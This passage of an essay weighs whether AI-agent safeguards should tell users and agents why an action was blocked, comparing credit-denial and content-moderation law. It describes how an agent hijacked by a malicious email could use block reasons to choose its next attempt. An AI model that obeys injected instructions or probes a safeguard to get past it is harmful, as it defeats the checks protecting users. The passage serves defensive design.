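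Some products also tell the agent why an action was blocked. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, gives the agent the reason along with an instruction not to try to get around the block. The reason helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it may also help an agent controlled by a malicious email choose its next attempt. After repeated blocks, Claude Code therefore asks the user, or ends the session if no user is there. This limits how much a manipulated agent can learn, but the same attacker can still start again in another session.

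Explanations also matter more when people can't predict a protection's decisions, as with automated reviewers. So the protections whose reasons are riskiest to reveal are often the ones whose decisions users most need explained.

### Reasons for refused loans and removed posts

Lawmakers have faced a similar conflict over credit decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific main reasons why a lender turned them down. Under the regulation that implements it, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but doesn't have to explain how each factor affected the decision. According to the official commentary, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

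The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other services that store users' content to give a user a clear and specific reason when they remove a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. They must also disclose whether they used automated tools to find the post or make the decision. All except small firms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong.

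Both laws give the person affected enough information to correct a mistake or challenge the decision, without requiring the company to publish its scoring formula or detection signals in these notices. The receptionist needs roughly the same kind of information from a block notice.

But giving reasons has different effects in lending and in security. An applicant who learns that he has too much debt can pay some of it off and become a safer borrower, whereas an attacker who learns why a filter stopped his email can reword it and is as dangerous as before. The Digital Services Act accounts for this by exempting deceptive high-volume commercial content, in other words spam, from the duty to give reasons. US banks are not even allowed to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction to the authorities.

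A vendor of AI assistants could follow the same approach. It would give reasons to customers whose work it interrupts, but withhold them when it has good evidence that an account is being used to test attacks. Some of these accounts will belong to honest researchers, so the vendor should give them another way to ask for the reasons, such as a programme like OpenAI's, which pays people who report weaknesses.

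### False confidence and weaker protections

An explanation can also do harm without helping any attacker, because people may trust a protection too much after reading about it. Similarly, some participants in the HAT-Lab experiment trusted AI more after they saw a warning and missed the attack.

A vendor that worries about attackers may publish what its filter does but leave out its limits. Customers then read only the reassuring information, while attackers can still discover the limits by testing. A vendor that is unwilling to disclose an important limit should not advertise the protection in a way that implies the limit doesn't exist.

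The other danger is that people choose a protection because it is easy to explain, although a mechanism that can be explained in one sentence is often easier to check too. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protections as small and simple as possible because people don't notice their errors in normal use, so someone has to inspect them line by line.

But some attacks get past every simple rule. Suppose the vendor offers an automated reviewer alongside the address list, and the manager turns it off because she can't explain its decisions to patients. The list will still stop email to strangers, but it won't stop the assistant from sending a listed dentist every patient's records when he asked for only one patient's. The reviewer might have caught that mistake. The manager can keep the reviewer and still be honest with her patients by telling them that the assistant emails records only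 to dentists on her list, and that a second check catches some other mistakes but not all of them.
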